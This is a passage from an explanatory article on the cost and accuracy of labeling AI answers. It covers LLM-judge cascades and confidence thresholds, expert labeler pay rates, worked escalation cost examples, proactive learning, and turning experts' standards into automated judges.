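| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
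| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, live test (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench with other answers, live test (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On RewardBench, the cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes and JEV was seldom confident when it was wrong. In the live test, whose procedure the researchers fixed in advance, the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly but cut the cost by only a quarter. A weak first judge does not necessarily make the final verdicts worse, but it saves little money.

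Using GPT-6 as the baseline also makes the cascade's savings look larger. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and scored 1.1 points higher on the public benchmarks, so a developer could have saved half the money by switching models, without building a cascade.

### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, Li and colleagues ran both judges on a small sample of pairs with known answers and calculated the cascade's accuracy at each possible threshold. They then chose the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within two points of the expensive judge's. A lower threshold costs less because the cascade accepts more of JEV's verdicts.

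This rule can go badly wrong when the sample is small. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the expensive judge, it set the threshold at 70%, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, where it escalated only 28.5% of the pairs. Only 32 of the sample's 96 pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs had the most influence on the threshold.

The researchers recommend a more cautious rule. Each item in the sample scores 1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only the expensive judge was right, and 0 otherwise. If *d* is the average score, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of items, the threshold is acceptable when

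d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. In one sample of 100 pairs, accuracy fell by exactly two points at a threshold of 90%, a loss the simple rule would have allowed. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the researchers raised the threshold to 95%.

In simulations, the simple rule produced a threshold that lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time. With about 100 labeled pairs, the cautious rule did so about 5% of the time, and less than 1% of the time when each benchmark had its own threshold. The benchmarks included known answers for free, but a developer with new questions about medicine or law would have to pay experts for answers before escalating anything.

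### Confident mistakes

A cascade never corrects a mistake that the first judge makes confidently. At a threshold of 90%, the program would accept 1,253 of JEV's verdicts on RewardBench and JudgeBench, of which 27 (about 2%) are wrong. The error rate depends on the material. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how answers are written, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of its confident verdicts when the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

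Escalation also fails when the next judge makes the same mistake. GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench but repeated the other 15. On other benchmarks, some apparent shared errors were problems with the reference labels. A team member reviewed 26 disputed factual items on which both judges had been marked wrong, and in 24 the evidence did not support the reference label.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found far more overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 84 most confident errors on material that people had rated, such as student essays and chatbot conversations, and had three inexpensive language models judge the same items. The models repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with JEV were at most 2.7 points more accurate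 than the best single judge, though they often cost less than half as much as the best language model.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues mostly used questions with definite answers and a much stronger second judge. Where several people had rated an item in Rao and Callison-Burch's data, most of JEV's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on, so some of those errors may be differences of opinion.

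To find the confident mistakes, a developer still has to send a random sample of accepted verdicts to experts. At JEV's error rate on the two benchmarks, the experts would check about 46 accepted verdicts for each mistake they found.

### What labelers earn

In these cascades, the expensive judge costs about a cent per verdict, while a human expert can cost thousands of times as much. Current pay figures come mainly from the job board AITraining.jobs' own data, which cover advertised rates rather than actual earnings. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, across 3,262 rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for programming. The board may earn a commission when someone signs up through one of its links, so it benefits if the work looks attractive.

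The companies that recruit labelers, called platforms, pay very different rates for the same kind of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares their advertised rates for the four weeks ending December 4.

| Kind of work | Lowest platform's median, per hour | Highest platform's median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
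| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Work in English, all subjects | $12 | $160 |

Part of the spread in pay comes from platforms hiring in different countries. But among law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform still offered 12.5 times as much as the worst-paying one ($300 against $24).

News reports describe similar rates at the top of the market. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400. The average labeler earns much less. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, one of the largest platforms, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, or less than three hours' pay at the job board's median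 rate.

All of these figures are what workers earn, and AI companies pay more. Mercor sells training data to AI companies, so its price normally has to cover recruiting, checking, rejected work and profit as well as wages. Neither the advertised rates nor Mercor's daily total shows the markup. If a platform charged one and a half times what it pays workers (an invented figure), an expert judgment with $75 in wages would cost the developer $112.50.

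### Four ways to label 10,000 answers

Suppose a developer needs labels for 10,000 answers, 15% of which are hard. All the inputs are invented, though the hourly rates are within the range that platforms advertise. Costs include only wages.

| | Time per answer | Hourly pay | Cost per label | Right on easy answers | Right on hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 5 minutes | $20 | $1.67 | 90% | 50% |
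| Expert | 30 minutes | $150 | $75 | 95% | 85% |

With escalation, non-experts label everything first, and an expert's label replaces theirs on each escalated answer.

| Plan | Labels right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts only | 84.0% | About $17,000 |
| Experts only | 93.5% | $750,000 |
| Escalate every hard answer and no easy one | 89.3% | About $129,000 |
| Escalate 60% of the hard answers and no easy one | 87.2% | About $84,000 |

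Perfect escalation adds 525 correct labels to the number non-experts produce alone, at $214 each. Using experts for everything adds another 425, but at about $1,460 each, because the experts spend most of their time on answers that non-experts usually get right.

An escalation system that misses 40% of the hard answers saves $45,000 but yields 210 fewer correct labels. The saving appears in the budget immediately, while the wrong labels go unnoticed unless someone checks them. A developer who judges escalation systems by cost could therefore prefer one that misses more.

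### What false alarms add to the bill

No system sends experts only hard answers. The system in the next table sends them 60% of the hard answers and, by mistake, some easy ones.

| Easy answers escalated | Labels right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | About $84,000 |
| 10% | 87.6% | About $148,000 |
| 20% | 88.0% | About $212,000 |
| 50% | 89.3% | About $403,000 |

A system that escalates half of the easy answers is as accurate as perfect escalation but costs three times as much. Experts are only five points more accurate than non-experts on easy answers, so each extra correct label costs $1,500. If experts could recognize each easy answer in five minutes, wrongly escalating 10% of the easy answers would add about $11,000 to the cost instead of $64,000.

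The high cost of human experts also limits what a developer can borrow from automated cascades. In their live test, Li and colleagues escalated 74% of the pairs. If the next judge had been an expert at $75 per label, escalating at that rate would have cost $555,000 for 10,000 answers.

A common way to decide which answers to escalate is to have two non-experts label each one and call an expert when they disagree. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the non-experts make independent errors, and experts are as accurate on disputed answers as on others. The non-experts will then disagree on 18% of the easy answers and half of the hard ones. This plan gets 93.5% of the labels right for about $204,000, the same accuracy as having experts label everything for $750,000.

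It does so well because non-experts get easy answers wrong too. A single non-expert makes 850 mistakes on the easy answers and 750 on the hard ones. Most of the mistakes on easy answers are slips, which a second person seldom repeats.

Now suppose the two non-experts have the same beliefs about the hard answers, so they always agree on them but are still right half the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared beliefs on hard answers |
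|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to experts | 2,280 | 1,530 |
| Cost | About $204,000 | About $148,000 |
| Labels right, all answers | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| Labels right, hard answers | 67.5% | 50% |

Experts see none of the hard answers, and the bill falls by a quarter. The developer could notice the problem only if experts checked some of the answers the non-experts agreed on.

### Choosing a labeler by price and accuracy

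Computer scientists were working on this trade-off long before language models. In 2008, Donmez and Carbonell proposed choosing the item and the labeler together, so that a program could weigh a cheap, unreliable labeler against an expensive, reliable one. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, write the score for each combination as

chance of getting an answer × chance that it is right × value of the label / cost

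A label's value is high when the program is unsure about the item and the item resembles many others. The program picks the combination with the highest score, and the developer keeps buying labels until the budget runs out. According to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), later work has confirmed that dividing a label's value by its cost can reduce the total bill.

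But taken literally, the formula can favor labelers who know nothing. In the 10,000-answer example, a non-expert is right on 50% of the hard answers and charges $1.67, which gives a score of 0.30 if the label's value is 1. The expert's score is 0.011, so the program would choose the non-expert. As in the break-even rule, the developer should count only the accuracy a labeler adds to what the developer would have without them. If the alternative is a coin toss, the non-expert adds nothing and the expert adds 35 percentage points, so the expert is the better choice at any price the developer can afford.

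The program also needs an estimate of each labeler's accuracy before it can choose. Donmez and Carbonell's method spends part of the budget on this by grouping similar items, asking labelers about a typical item from each group, and using the results to estimate how they would do on nearby items. Wray and Zilberstein keep a similar procedure but acknowledge its strong assumption that a labeler who declines one question will probably decline similar ones. Their program also plans several questions ahead while tracking how many labels are probably right. In tests with simulated labelers, it matched or improved on the earlier method.

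A developer can also predict mistakes directly. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* uses the example of a medical resident and a more expensive physician who both label some of the same images. A program learns where the resident's labels tend to differ from the physician's, then sends images of that kind to the physician. The researchers designed it to rarely miss a difference, even if it sends the physician more images unnecessarily.

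This approach can catch confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold can't. If the resident always misreads the same harmless mark as disease, the program can learn to send such images to the physician however sure the resident is. But the physician has to label some images with that mark at the start.

### Turning experts' standards into an automated judge

An automated judge can also apply experts' standards to new answers once those standards are written down. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organization Forum AI does this. Its staff interviewed senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, about specific AI answers and asked what had led to each verdict. They used the interviews to write a set of standards, then had other experts apply them. When those experts kept disagreeing about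 a rule, the team rewrote it. They then adjusted an automated judge until its verdicts matched the experts' labels as closely as possible.

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, used this method to test how well models answer questions about the news. They say they automated the work because expert review is too expensive for continual testing. Experts labeled about 2,500 items for calibration and testing. The table shows how closely experts agreed with each other on new items, and how well the automated judge matched their final labels. The judge's F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses cases or raises false alarms.

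| Question | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Automated judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source a state-controlled outlet? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Clearer guidelines helped the experts themselves, whose agreement on source types rose from 0.74 with the first version to 0.82 with the revised one. The automated judge did less well on some rarer source types, and the test of source quality covered only about 150 items. Forum AI also built the judges it tested, though Goldfarb and colleagues report that these clearly outperformed leading models that lacked the experts' standards.

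The cost of such a judge is mostly fixed. Suppose the interviews take 100 hours at $400 an hour, and two experts, each paid $150 an hour, both spend 15 minutes on each of 2,500 items. All of these inputs except the number of items are invented. The total is $227,500, which would pay for about 3,000 expert labels at $75 each. That is about $23 per answer if the judge grades 10,000 answers, and about 23 cents if it grades a million. For news, the developer must also pay to keep the judge current, because Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 questions each month.

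Written standards suit questions where an expert can explain the rule, such as what type of source something is, but they can't supply knowledge the experts lacked. When experts reasonably disagree, Forum AI asks a larger group and, if that fails, takes a majority vote. The judge then learns a single answer to a question on which the profession disagrees.

Under the rule for factual claims, experts mark a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and otherwise mark it as true, even when the evidence is ambiguous. This avoids unfairly marking a model's claims as errors. But a judge trained on these labels will also accept false claims that nobody can check, and its score won't drop because the reference labels contain the same mistake.

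### When no expert can check the answer

Experts charge for their time whether or not they can tell which answer is right. If a label costs *c*, the expert is right with probability *h*, and the available label is right with probability *m*, each extra right label costs

c / (h − m)

For the hard answers in the 10,000-answer example, *c* is $75 and *m* is 50%.

| Expert's accuracy on hard answers | Cost of each extra right label |
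|---|---|
| 85% | $214 |
| 70% | $375 |
| 60% | $750 |
| 55% | $1,500 |
| 50% | No number of labels is enough |

Hiring several experts doesn't avoid the problem. If five experts are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, but each extra correct label costs about $2,050.

The developer also can't calculate these costs without reference labels, because *h* and *m* are unknown. Setting the threshold in a cascade requires reference labels too, and Li and colleagues could do it only because they had questions with known answers. A threshold set on easier questions may not work on harder ones, since even two benchmarks with known answers needed different thresholds.

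A model's confidence may not help identify its mistakes either. Li and colleagues also had JEV and two other models check 200 general chatbot replies for made-up information, without any source to compare them with. The models agreed with human labels only 54–56% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 91–96%. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

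For such answers, the developer may get more from paying for evidence than for another opinion. A pharmacist may be unable to say whether a new combination of drugs is safe, but researchers could find out by running a trial. The trial can cost far more than any label in the example and take months or years. The developer can also leave the answer out of training, which adds no cost but leaves the model uncorrected on that question.
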